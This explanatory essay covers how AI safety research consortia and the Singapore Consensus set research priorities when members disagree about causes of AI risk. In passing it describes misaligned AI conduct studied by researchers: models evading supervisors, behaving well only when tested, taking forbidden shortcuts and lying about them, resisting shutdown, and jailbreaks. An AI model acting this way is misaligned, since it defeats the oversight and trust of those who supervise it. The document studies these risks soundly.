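# How AI safety research consortia set shared priorities when members disagree about basic causes

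## What is an AI safety research consortium?

An AI safety research consortium is a standing arrangement in which independent organisations plan or carry out research on the dangers of AI together. The members may be rival companies, government institutes, universities or charities, and each keeps its own staff, budget and confidential information. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that government institutes could save time and money by dividing up the work, and that shared definitions would let countries measure AI systems on a common scale. But members have to agree on what to work on together, which is difficult when one thinks the chief danger is people who misuse AI and another thinks it is AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

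### Consortia and their neighbours

A single laboratory has one employer and one director, who can settle arguments about priorities. Some researchers and policymakers want such a laboratory for AI, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics organisation. Their proposals differ so much about what it would do that RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorted them into five concepts. A grant programme is looser than a laboratory because it pays outside researchers, who need not agree with one another or meet.

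Standards bodies write rules for others to follow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch one by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that they modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan's outlet had not independently verified the plan, and the body's enforcement powers remain unknown.

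Signatories to a pledge make promises mostly about their own conduct. Companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed under the White House's AI accord to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Six states and ten companies back another pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security, though BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was not yet clear how the pledge would be enforced.

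Real organisations mix these forms. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry non-profit for developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. It supports standards as well as research, and some members also use it commercially. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three firms were exchanging information through the FMF to catch competitors that use the firms' model outputs to train cheaper models. The Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute leads, is a grant programme, but it belongs here because sixteen separate backers have committed resources to one research agenda.

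### Four shared decisions

Members of a consortium have to decide together what to study, who gets the money, who sees which data and models, and who settles disputes.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) offers a new network of government institutes three criteria for choosing research topics. A topic should be urgent and important for AI safety, suit the institutes' skills, and be one on which they can achieve more together than separately. Members can probably agree about their skills and about where joint work would help. Importance is harder to agree on, because members' judgments of it depend on what they think makes AI dangerous.

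Not every consortium pools money. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reported that participants in the research consortium of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contribute expertise, products, data or models. The resources they have to divide are therefore largely staff time and access. The Alignment Project awards grants of £50,000 to £1 million and can add computing power and expert support. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with civil society groups, has a rule against donors steering its work. Its *Transparency and Governance* describes its main corporate funding as general support that no company can earmark for a particular programme.

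Sharing data and models among consortium members lets others check a result, but it can also spoil the test. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), lets non-members join its safety group. But MLCommons (2026) promises developers private benchmarks, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. Canada's AI safety institute has defended a similar compromise, in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as datasets on biological weapons. NIST handles access through a cooperative research and development agreement that each member signs with the agency.

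Consortia differ most in their arrangements for disputes. Representatives of the member firms sit on the FMF's operating board. The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. These directors approve the overall strategy but may not decide a project's conclusions. At MLCommons, companies and academics can vote. *Get Involved*, MLCommons' 2025 membership page, lists large charities and government bodies only as non-voting observers, at the same $90,000 a year as a large company. NIST has more power than the members of its own consortium. When it changed the group's name and scope in May 2026, it required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the change.

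### Causal accounts and method commitments

A causal account is a view of what chiefly produces the danger from AI. Four are common among the members of these bodies.

On the misuse account, the danger comes from people who use a capable model to do harm they could not do alone. For instance, someone with little training in biology might get a model to explain how to make a pathogen. The FMF's work leans toward this account, since its stated focus is serious threats to public safety, such as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

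Other researchers worry mainly that a model will learn the wrong goals in training, a problem they call misalignment. This could happen without anyone intending harm. A model rewarded for finishing tasks might learn to get around every obstacle, including the people who supervise it. The Alignment Project describes the problem this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two challenges: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them.

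Competitive pressure between developers is a different kind of cause because it lies outside the model. A company that wants six more months of testing releases its model now because it expects a rival to release first if it waits. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to slow down and coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed because he thought developers already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

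Other harms come from ordinary failures of deployment and institutions. For example, an employer might buy a tool for screening job applicants that rejects qualified people from one group, and nobody is responsible for checking for this. Much of the Partnership on AI's output concerns failures of this kind. Its annual report (Partnership on AI, 2026) lists guidelines on demographic data that address algorithmic discrimination, along with work on labour, synthetic media and the use of AI inside companies.

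These accounts are compatible, and one event can support several of them. Fladgate also reported that on 20 September 2026 an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it manually. A researcher who worries about misalignment will ask why the model needed to be stopped. Someone who studies institutions will ask how a faulty switch got past the company's checks, and a critic of the race between developers will ask whether the company had time to do any checks.

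Members also disagree about which kinds of evidence count. The most familiar kind is behavioural testing, in which testers give a model prompts or tasks and score what it does. AILuminate v1.0, the MLCommons safety benchmark, tests models this way across twelve categories of hazard, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024).

Some researchers prefer to examine the numerical activity inside a model to find the processes behind its answers. They might look for signs that the model distinguishes a test from real use, which may not be apparent from its answers. This work requires deep access to the model, which companies guard closely.

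Mathematical proofs can give stronger guarantees, but they cover fewer cases. A theorist might prove that a supervisor with limited computing time can catch every false answer from a stronger system, but the guarantee holds only where the proof's assumptions do. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises the Alignment Project, argues that such guarantees suit a problem whose solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. Roughly, she means that a capable system searching for high scores will also find the weak points in any safeguard.

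Field studies examine systems already in use. The Partnership on AI, for example, drew lessons from case studies by 18 organisations that support its framework for synthetic media. Such studies can reveal failures that laboratory tests missed, but only after people have started using the systems.

People who agree on a cause can still disagree on method. Two people who both fear misalignment may argue about whether a behavioural test could ever detect it, because a model that recognised the test might behave well until it was over. The Alignment Project's advisers favour different approaches in their statements on the UK AI Security Institute's site. Lincoln wants provable guarantees, while Marcelo Mattar, who works on psychology and neural science at New York University, looks to cognitive science. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, values technical work partly because it could clarify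 how severe the risks are.

### The main bodies

The table describes six bodies as of late 2026, chiefly from their own publications. NIST announced its consortium in 2023 and dates its founding to 2024. The consortium's later work is hard to establish because NIST has not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out. The table therefore lists the work NIST has assigned to the consortium's task groups. The institutes' network is the international network of government AI safety institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists its members and founding date. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduced the network's first guidance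 document, which covers evaluations, or structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do.

| Body | Founded | Members | Source of money | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Developers of frontier models | Fees from member firms | Best practices; exchange of safety and security information |
| NIST AI Consortium | Announced 2023, founded 2024 | More than 280 companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies | NIST runs it; members contribute expertise, products, data or models | Planned: draft standards, evaluation methods, documentation templates |
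| Institutes' network | November 2024 | Institutes of nine countries and the European Union | Public money, through each institute | Best-practice guidance for outside evaluators |
| Alignment Project | 2025 | Government, corporate, venture and charitable funders | The same funders | Over £27 million in grants to more than 60 projects |
| MLCommons' AI safety work | 2023 | Companies, academics and individual volunteers | Mainly company membership dues | The AILuminate benchmark |
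| Partnership on AI | 2016 | More than 150 companies, non-profits, universities and media organisations | 53% corporate, 47% philanthropic in 2025 | Reports, guidance and frameworks |

The Alignment Project has the least certain future of the six. Applications are closed, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

Membership overlaps heavily. Microsoft helped found the FMF, belongs to the NIST consortium, backs the Alignment Project, supports MLCommons' plan for a safety label on AI products and is a partner of the Partnership on AI. The only body it cannot join is the institutes' network, which admits only governments. Because of this overlap, a body's view of what causes AI risk does not necessarily reflect the views of all its funders. A large company can support work on misuse through one body and on misalignment through another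 without ranking the two, but a consortium with a fixed budget has to rank them.

### One test or two

Suppose two members of a consortium each propose to test whether a frontier model can break into a well-defended computer network. One is worried about misuse and wants to know how much the model could help a criminal. The other is worried about misalignment and wants to know whether the model could escape its developer's network. They can develop a single test and split the cost without discussing why each of them wants it.

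If the same two members had enough money for one more evaluation, they would want different tests, and a model could pass either one and fail the other. The French evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change the next step. The member who fears misuse has to decide whether the model's safeguards are good enough for public release, and so wants skilled testers to spend a week trying to get instructions for making a pathogen from the model. The member who fears misalignment has to decide whether the model can work without supervision, and so wants to give it a long, harmless task with a forbidden shortcut and watch what it does when no user has asked for anything bad.

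## What do members disagree about?

Most evidence on this question comes from surveys of individual AI researchers, whether or not they belong to a consortium. These surveys show which disagreements a consortium is likely to bring in when it recruits from the field.

### Beliefs about the danger

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about a tenth replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics. Only 9%, or about ten people at most, were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

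Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field found two clusters of belief in their answers. People who see AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that humans can always switch off a system that behaves badly. People who see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to develop drives such as self-preservation and to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. These clusters are only tendencies, because Field linked any two beliefs whose correlation reached 0.25, a threshold low enough that many people could hold some beliefs from each cluster.

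The professional groups differed most on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers gave that statement an average rating of 1.57, and industry respondents gave it 3.57. Among all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Members who think a risk is overstated may still be willing to fund research on it.

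Many respondents did not know basic terms in safety research. For instance, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term means that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Similarly, 58% were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought humans could always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the others.

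Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The survey supports this only weakly, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the worry may come first. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, including a summary of the case for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and their answers barely changed. People can learn only a little from one short passage, but a consortium shouldn't expect a briefing paper to get its members to agree.

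Some of these answers are probably out of date. Only 27% of respondents thought existing methods could produce AI that does science better than the best human scientists, and 42% thought such AI was too far away to worry about.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked a larger and more specialised group of 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. The experts answered in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which the experts saw the group's ratings and anonymous reasons before the second and third rounds and could revise their own answers.

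The experts still spread their concerns widely. When each picked the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks got 26.8%, the highest share, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. The severity ratings were even closer. On a five-point scale, weapons and cyberattacks and competition between developers both averaged 3.49. The first is the central worry of the misuse account and the second is the central worry of the competition account, so a consortium could not use the averages to choose between the two accounts.

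Experts gave severity ratings only for the risks they said they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated some risks, and specialists may well overrate the danger they study. The list of top concerns avoids this problem because everyone chose from all 24 risks. The two rankings differ, with overreliance on AI eighth among top concerns but only twentieth for severity.

### Who works with whom

AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Safety researchers mostly study how to control capable systems and prevent catastrophes, while ethics researchers mostly study accountability and harms, such as bias, from systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this separation. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for keywords typical of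 each field, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers.

Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. Of the co-author ties, 83.1% joined people from the same community. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of those chains. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random among the same authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, which is true in most fields, so it is weak evidence that a few brokers hold these two fields together. The distance between the communities is better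 evidence of a divide. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks.

The 83.1% figure also doesn't show the large group of authors who used keywords from both fields, which Roytburg and Miller put at 51% of authors with two or more papers. Their percentages for safety, for ethics and for the whole network fit together exactly if the network contained only two groups, so they seem to have left these authors out of the calculation or assigned each one to safety or ethics.

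Separate co-authorship means that many members of a mixed consortium will have had little practice defending their assumptions to someone from the other field. It doesn't prove that people disagree, since researchers usually write with colleagues from their own department.

### From causes to projects

A disagreement about causes matters to a consortium only if it changes the research that members want. The best direct evidence on whether it does is *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), which is now rather old. McLean interviewed 17 safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked which research would reduce existential risk the most. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and all of them already took existential risk seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential early safety group,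 was available. The numbers therefore cannot be generalised to the whole field, but the reasoning behind the answers is still useful.

Seven interviewees accepted some version of the scenario in which a misaligned AI system takes control of the world, and two argued against it. One of the two, Alex Turner, pointed out that language models usually understand what a user means from a few words. He thought that if an AI system ever took over, it would be because a human had told it to.

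Some interviewees chose their projects because of what they feared. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at around 5%. She therefore wanted more open-source models, so that ordinary people could have their own AI systems. Another interviewee considered the misuse of open-source models an existential threat. If both belonged to the same consortium, it could not fund open-source models without increasing the danger that the second interviewee feared.

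Researchers also disagreed about method. Evan Hubinger thought deception was the main property to look for in a model, and that only mechanistic interpretability, the close study of a model's internals, could rule it out. Ajeya Cotra wanted to shift effort toward behavioural tests, which she thought might provide up to 85% of what was needed. She doubted there was time to wait for breakthroughs in interpretability.

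The table shows how three causal accounts can lead people to choose different projects and interpret the same finding differently. In that finding, a model under test takes a forbidden shortcut and then lies about it to the testers. The first projects resemble proposals from McLean's interviews. The last two columns are inferences from the accounts, because McLean did not ask what would change people's minds.

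| Causal account | Project to fund first | Result that would change their minds | How they would read the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Make models harder to jailbreak, that is, to trick into ignoring their safeguards | In controlled trials, people with the model do no better at dangerous tasks than people with a search engine | It matters most if criminals could exploit it, for example in fraud. They would test whether users can trigger it |
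| Misalignment | Use interpretability to detect deception | More capable models stay honest even when they cannot tell that anyone is watching, and researchers find no hidden goals inside them | Training may have rewarded the wrong behaviour. They would look inside the model for the source of the lie |
| Competition between developers | Find ways for an outside body to detect who is training large models | Developers repeatedly delay profitable releases to fix safety problems, although rivals go ahead and no law requires a delay | The developer's response matters most. They would ask whether it will postpone the release |

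People with these three views would find it hard to change one another's minds. A misalignment researcher could reasonably discount a long record of honest answers if the model might have recognised the tests. A critic of the race between developers could treat one delayed release as an exception.

### Causes, values, timescales and interests

Members who agree about causes can still disagree about priorities. Suppose two members agree that a hiring tool will unfairly reject thousands of applicants this year, and that a new model has a one in a thousand chance of helping someone start a pandemic. They may still want to fund different projects, because one gives priority to people already being harmed and the other to preventing the largest possible loss. More data would not settle this, since they already agree on the facts.

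Saeri and colleagues found disagreements about both facts and values in their Delphi study. They regard disputes about who is exposed to a risk as largely empirical, so better evidence could in principle resolve them. Disputes about who should be responsible are largely about values. For example, experts can disagree about whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harms caused by AI systems interacting with one another, because they differ on how far along a chain of causes responsibility should reach.

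People often mix factual and moral claims in a single argument. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint that safety research on unlikely catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from harms that people already suffer. Someone could trace budgets to investigate whether the money really moved, but how much priority present victims deserve is a moral question. If a consortium answered only the factual question, some of its critics would reasonably remain unsatisfied.

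The opposite mistake is to treat a factual doubt as a moral failing. A member who votes against research on AI takeover may sound indifferent to human extinction when they just think a takeover is very unlikely. Researchers who study bias can be misunderstood in a similar way. Two of McLean's interviewees said that many people in AI safety had too quickly dismissed ethicists' concerns on the grounds that extinction would be infinitely worse. That argument doesn't address the view of an ethicist who doubts that extinction is likely.

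Members who disagree about timescales may differ over forecasts or priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, observe that the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics is often a proxy for one about present harms and long-term risks. Someone may put off work on a long-term risk because they expect the danger to arrive late, or because they think present problems should come first whatever the date. One of Field's survey statements, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", combines these two reasons, so it is unclear how many of the 42% who agreed with it were making a forecast. A consortium could separate the two by asking members when they expect a danger to appear, and then whether they would fund work on it now if it were ten years away.

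Commercial interest is harder to identify because people rarely give it as their reason. A company that sells access to its models has some reason to favour the misuse account, since it can address misuse with filters and customer checks and keep selling. If the main danger is competition, the remedy may be to release models later. Three of McLean's interviewees worried that the safety community was too close to the leading AI companies. Researchers at those companies may want their employer to win the race, and their contracts may limit what they can say, sometimes for life.

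Dario Amodei's call for developers to slow down together could help a company that is already near the front, and Mark Zuckerberg's view that developers already have good reasons to be careful could help Meta avoid new rules. But these interests do not show who is right about developers' incentives. Universities and charities have interests too, because their grants depend on funders believing that their subject is important.

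One way to tell these disagreements apart is to ask members, before a study starts, which result would change their recommendation. Someone with a factual doubt should be able to name one, while someone with a moral objection may admit that no result would matter. If a member names a result and then raises a new objection after the study produces it, colleagues have some reason to suspect that the member has an interest at stake, although people also defend theories they sincerely believe this way. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a more formal approach, a joint study with people who disagree about AI risk.

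### Is the disagreement exaggerated?

These differences may have only a limited effect on what work groups fund. The FMF, the institutes' network and MLCommons all work on testing models, although their members give different reasons for it. *Expert Survey* (2025) scored research areas by importance and tractability, and tests for deception and related behaviour came third, though only four people rated them. Adam Gleave, another of McLean's interviewees, argued that safety and ethics researchers mostly want the same things in practice, such as independent audits and more testing.

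Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide the broadest evidence for the sceptic. They compared 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that the fields share many problems, including models that are hard to interpret, misleading benchmarks and inadequate governance. But 95.4% of the papers showed little real engagement with the other field. That percentage may make the fields look more hostile to each other than they are, because someone writing about noisy data has no particular reason to discuss ethics. It also depends on scores from a language model. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores.

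But a shared topic can cover very different projects. Ethics researchers who study interpretability often want to know whether a person can understand and challenge an automated decision. An applicant refused a loan, for example, might need to know what to change before applying again. Safety researchers more often want to understand a model's internal workings so that they can monitor and control it. A study could succeed at either task without helping much with the other. The two groups also tend to judge benchmarks differently, with ethics researchers looking for whether they reveal unfair outcomes and safety researchers for whether they reveal misuse or loss of control.

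Sometimes one group's solution causes the problem another group is trying to solve. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research in which methods for reducing toxic speech made language models biased against marginalised groups. A member worried about discrimination would want to withdraw such a method even if a member worried about toxic output might call it a success.

The sceptic also makes a claim about funding, on which there is little evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted papers but did not study budgets, and they list the influence of different funders as an open question. On the present evidence, a consortium's members could probably agree on interpretability or evaluation as a heading in its research plan. They would be more likely to disagree when they had to write the call for proposals and decide which systems to examine and what would count as a good result.

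## How can members agree on an agenda but not on the reasons?

People often agree about what to do while disagreeing about why. Scholars in law, sociology and the history of science have each explained how groups manage this, but their explanations differ on when the agreement will break down.

### Agreeing only on the decision

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorised agreement" in a 1995 article to describe agreement on a decision among people who disagree about the reasons for it. For example, three people might support a law to protect endangered species. One thinks humans have duties to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and the third hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

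Groups reach such agreements by setting aside the deepest question and considering a specific proposal, which each member checks against their own reasons. If everybody can accept it, the group adopts it and states only the reasons they all share, which may be very few. Sunstein wrote mainly about judges, who have to decide cases together and have no time to settle moral philosophy first. He also thought colleagues could show respect by keeping quiet about their deep convictions.

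The agreement should last as long as each member's own reasons support it. For example, two members might share the cost of testing a model's hacking ability, one because it fears misuse and the other because it fears misalignment. If the developer then restricts the model to its own staff, the first member has less reason to keep paying, but the second has as much reason as before.

Sunstein also described the opposite case, in which people agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. The drafters of a constitution can all endorse equality and still disagree about affirmative action. The same can happen with research agendas, because most consist of headings, and a heading such as "interpretability" is closer to a principle than to a decision.

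A group can sometimes agree on a ranking without agreeing on the reasons if it has past decisions to copy, but AI safety consortia have few. Members of the US Sentencing Commission disagreed in the 1980s about whether punishment should give offenders what they deserve or prevent crime. Stephen Breyer, one of the commissioners, explained in 1988 that they got around this disagreement by starting from the average sentences judges had already imposed.

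Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They argued that researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about long-term ones could cooperate on selected policy projects while keeping their separate views. They did not study groups that had tried this.

### Shared objects and limited languages

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, for their 1989 article on what they called boundary objects. The museum depended on people with different aims. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to show how changes in the environment drive evolution. Annie Alexander, who paid for the museum, wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife before it disappeared. Many of the trappers who supplied animals wanted money.

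Grinnell dealt with this partly by standardising the work. Collectors had to preserve each animal in a set way, record where and when they caught it, and describe the habitat. A trapper could do this without knowing or caring about evolutionary theory.

The groups also relied on boundary objects, things they all used but understood differently. One was the map of California. Amateur collectors marked trails and campsites on it, while biologists filled the same outline with ecological zones. A boundary object needs a fixed part, so that one group can use what another produces, and enough flexibility for each group to adapt it to its own work.

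On this account, cooperation fails when one group changes the part that another group needs. If the trappers had stopped recording habitats, they could still have sold their animals, but Grinnell would have lost his evidence. A shared form for reporting AI incidents could fail the same way. A company mainly wants to know which safeguard broke, while a researcher who studies misalignment wants a log of everything the model did beforehand. If companies leave out the log to protect their secrets, they can still use the form, but it is nearly useless to the researcher.

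Star complained in 2010 that people had begun to apply the term "boundary object" to almost anything. A document that many groups have signed becomes a boundary object only if they go on to use it in their own work.

In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison argued that theorists, experimenters and instrument builders in physics form separate communities with their own standards of proof. They cooperate in what he called trading zones, an idea he took from research on trade between peoples who do not share a language. Traders can agree on an exchange even if the goods mean different things to each side, and they often develop a pidgin, a simplified language that covers little more than the trade. After long contact, a pidgin can grow into a full language.

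One of Galison's cases was the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Theoretical physicists there learned to leave out most of their field theory and give engineers simple rules relating a component's input to its output. The engineers could build with these rules without learning the theory. Galison's account implies that such agreement is narrow and depends on people continuing to work together. A consortium that meets once a year can expect less from a shared vocabulary than one whose members run experiments together every week.

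### The Singapore Consensus

The most ambitious shared research agenda so far is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It came out of a recurring conference in Singapore, where more than 100 people from 11 countries met on 26 April 2025. Participants came from many of the organisations that form research consortia, though the conference is not itself a consortium.

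The contributors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and at government institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and France. The head of the FMF and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research also took part. They all contributed as individuals and did not commit their employers. Nobody on the contributor list, or on the list for the 2026 edition, is identified as working for NIST.

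An eight-person planning committee prepared the first draft by combining proposals from the first *International AI Safety Report* with existing agendas, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, NIST and the UK AI Security Institute. The organisers sent the draft to every participant and revised it several times after written comments and discussion at the meeting. They aimed to keep points of "broad consensus among diverse researchers". They did not say how many objections would have kept a topic out, and they did not describe a vote.

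The committee sorted the topics by the stage at which someone would use the research:

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is.
- Development covers ways to specify what a system should do, build it, and check that it meets the specification.
- Control covers ways to monitor a system after release and intervene when it goes wrong.

This arrangement lets members avoid choosing between causal accounts, because addressing either misuse or misalignment takes work at all three stages. It also fits the principle of defence in depth, which is that several layers of protection are safer than one because any single layer may fail. A group that accepts this principle can include behavioural tests, field studies, interpretability and mathematical proof, all of which Song and colleagues list, without deciding which is best.

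Song and colleagues' treatment of loss of control is nearly a textbook case of Sunstein's mechanism. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Song and colleagues quote the first *International AI Safety Report*, which found that some experts consider this implausible within the next several years, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. They use this disagreement as a reason for more research. A sceptic can support a study hoping it will reassure people, while a worried colleague can support the same study as an early warning.

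Several topics could serve as boundary objects. Song and colleagues suggest, for instance, that interpretability might help researchers find signs of deception in a model and check whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from it. The first use would appeal to people worried about misalignment and the second to people worried about misuse. But these are only possible uses, and a list of topics doesn't show whether the two groups would share tools or results.

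The glossary looks more like one of Galison's pidgins. Researchers use "alignment" in incompatible ways, and many use it to mean that an AI system has the right goals and values. Song and colleagues point out that scientists still know little about what goals today's systems have, if any, so they define much current alignment work more modestly, as ensuring that AI behaves as intended. They also say that their definitions only specify how they use the words and are not better than anyone else's. Defining alignment by behavior lets people write a document together, but it leaves out many misalignment researchers' main worry, that a system could behave well and still have bad goals.

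Galison would also ask how much contact the participants had. Most met briefly, while a few people did much of the writing. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann helped coordinate the first Singapore document and were lead writers of the second, and both worked on the *International AI Safety Report*. The common vocabulary may therefore reflect how a small group of writers use these terms more than how the hundred or so people who commented do.

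Song and colleagues excluded research on AI policy from their list. That made agreement easier, but it left out more of the research that matters if competition is the basic cause than if the cause is something else. Stopping a race may take a law or a treaty, and the list excludes research on how to design one. It still includes some related technical work, such as hardware that could be used to check whether countries are keeping an agreement about AI.

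The list also isn't in order of importance. This is a little surprising, because the conference's web page, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, gives "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal. In practice, the participants prioritised only by deciding what to include.

### What changed in 2026

The conference met again in May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries updated the list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The 14-member steering committee included Chris Meserole of the FMF, and two people from the Partnership on AI contributed.

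The largest change was a fourth group of topics, societal resilience, meaning the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand harm that nobody prevented. In 2025 it had filled one short passage at the end of the control chapter. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues gave it a full chapter because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This suggests that the list can change in response to evidence without anyone settling the argument about causes. Someone who blames criminals and someone who blames careless companies can both see that more incidents are happening despite efforts to prevent them.

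They also sorted the research into seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), and loss of control. These areas match the causal accounts much more closely than the original stages did, which makes the choices between accounts easier to see. The paper lists urgent projects within each area but does not rank the areas.

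Work that recurs across all seven includes agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside testers, and shared incident reporting. Members can want this work for different reasons, so it is the kind Stix and Maas had in mind. But it is mostly infrastructure, and members may disagree again when they decide what to test in the shared facility.

Some disagreement now appears in the warnings attached to a topic. The 2025 list treated scalable oversight as a research frontier. The 2026 edition keeps it but warns that the same methods could help developers build systems that humans cannot reliably monitor. It also cautions against "safetywashing", the use of safety to justify work that brings no net safety benefit.

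Other disagreement has become harder to see. The 2026 section on loss of control no longer mentions the split among experts over how likely it is. Opinion may have shifted over the year, or the writers may have needed the space for new experiments, but someone who read only the second edition would not learn that the split had existed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report a high level of agreement about the topics, but openly concede in their conclusion that contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise them.

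### A report that governments do not have to approve

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) deals with disagreement differently. It reviews evidence about what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, but does not propose a research agenda or recommend policies.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads the team of more than 30 people who write the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The next draft goes to senior scientific advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report's list of nominators includes China, India and the European Union, but not the United States.

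The writers consider all these comments and use the ones they think appropriate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues state that the independent writing team had full discretion over the content and that the panel gave only technical feedback. A government can therefore object to a sentence but cannot remove it. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it.

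The rules date from the report's beginnings. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) required an open and publicly known process, subject to government confidentiality. The UK government also said the guiding principles drew on practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But governments have much less power over the AI report than over the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which its member governments approve line by line.

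The series records dissent by describing the range of expert opinion in the text. According to the UK government, an earlier report in the series was designed to highlight areas of uncertainty, consensus or dissent. The passage on loss of control that Song and colleagues quoted, for example, sets out three positions without choosing one. The 2026 edition similarly presents it as plausible that AI progress by 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A consortium could use such passages to identify what its members need to investigate, but not which investigation should come first.

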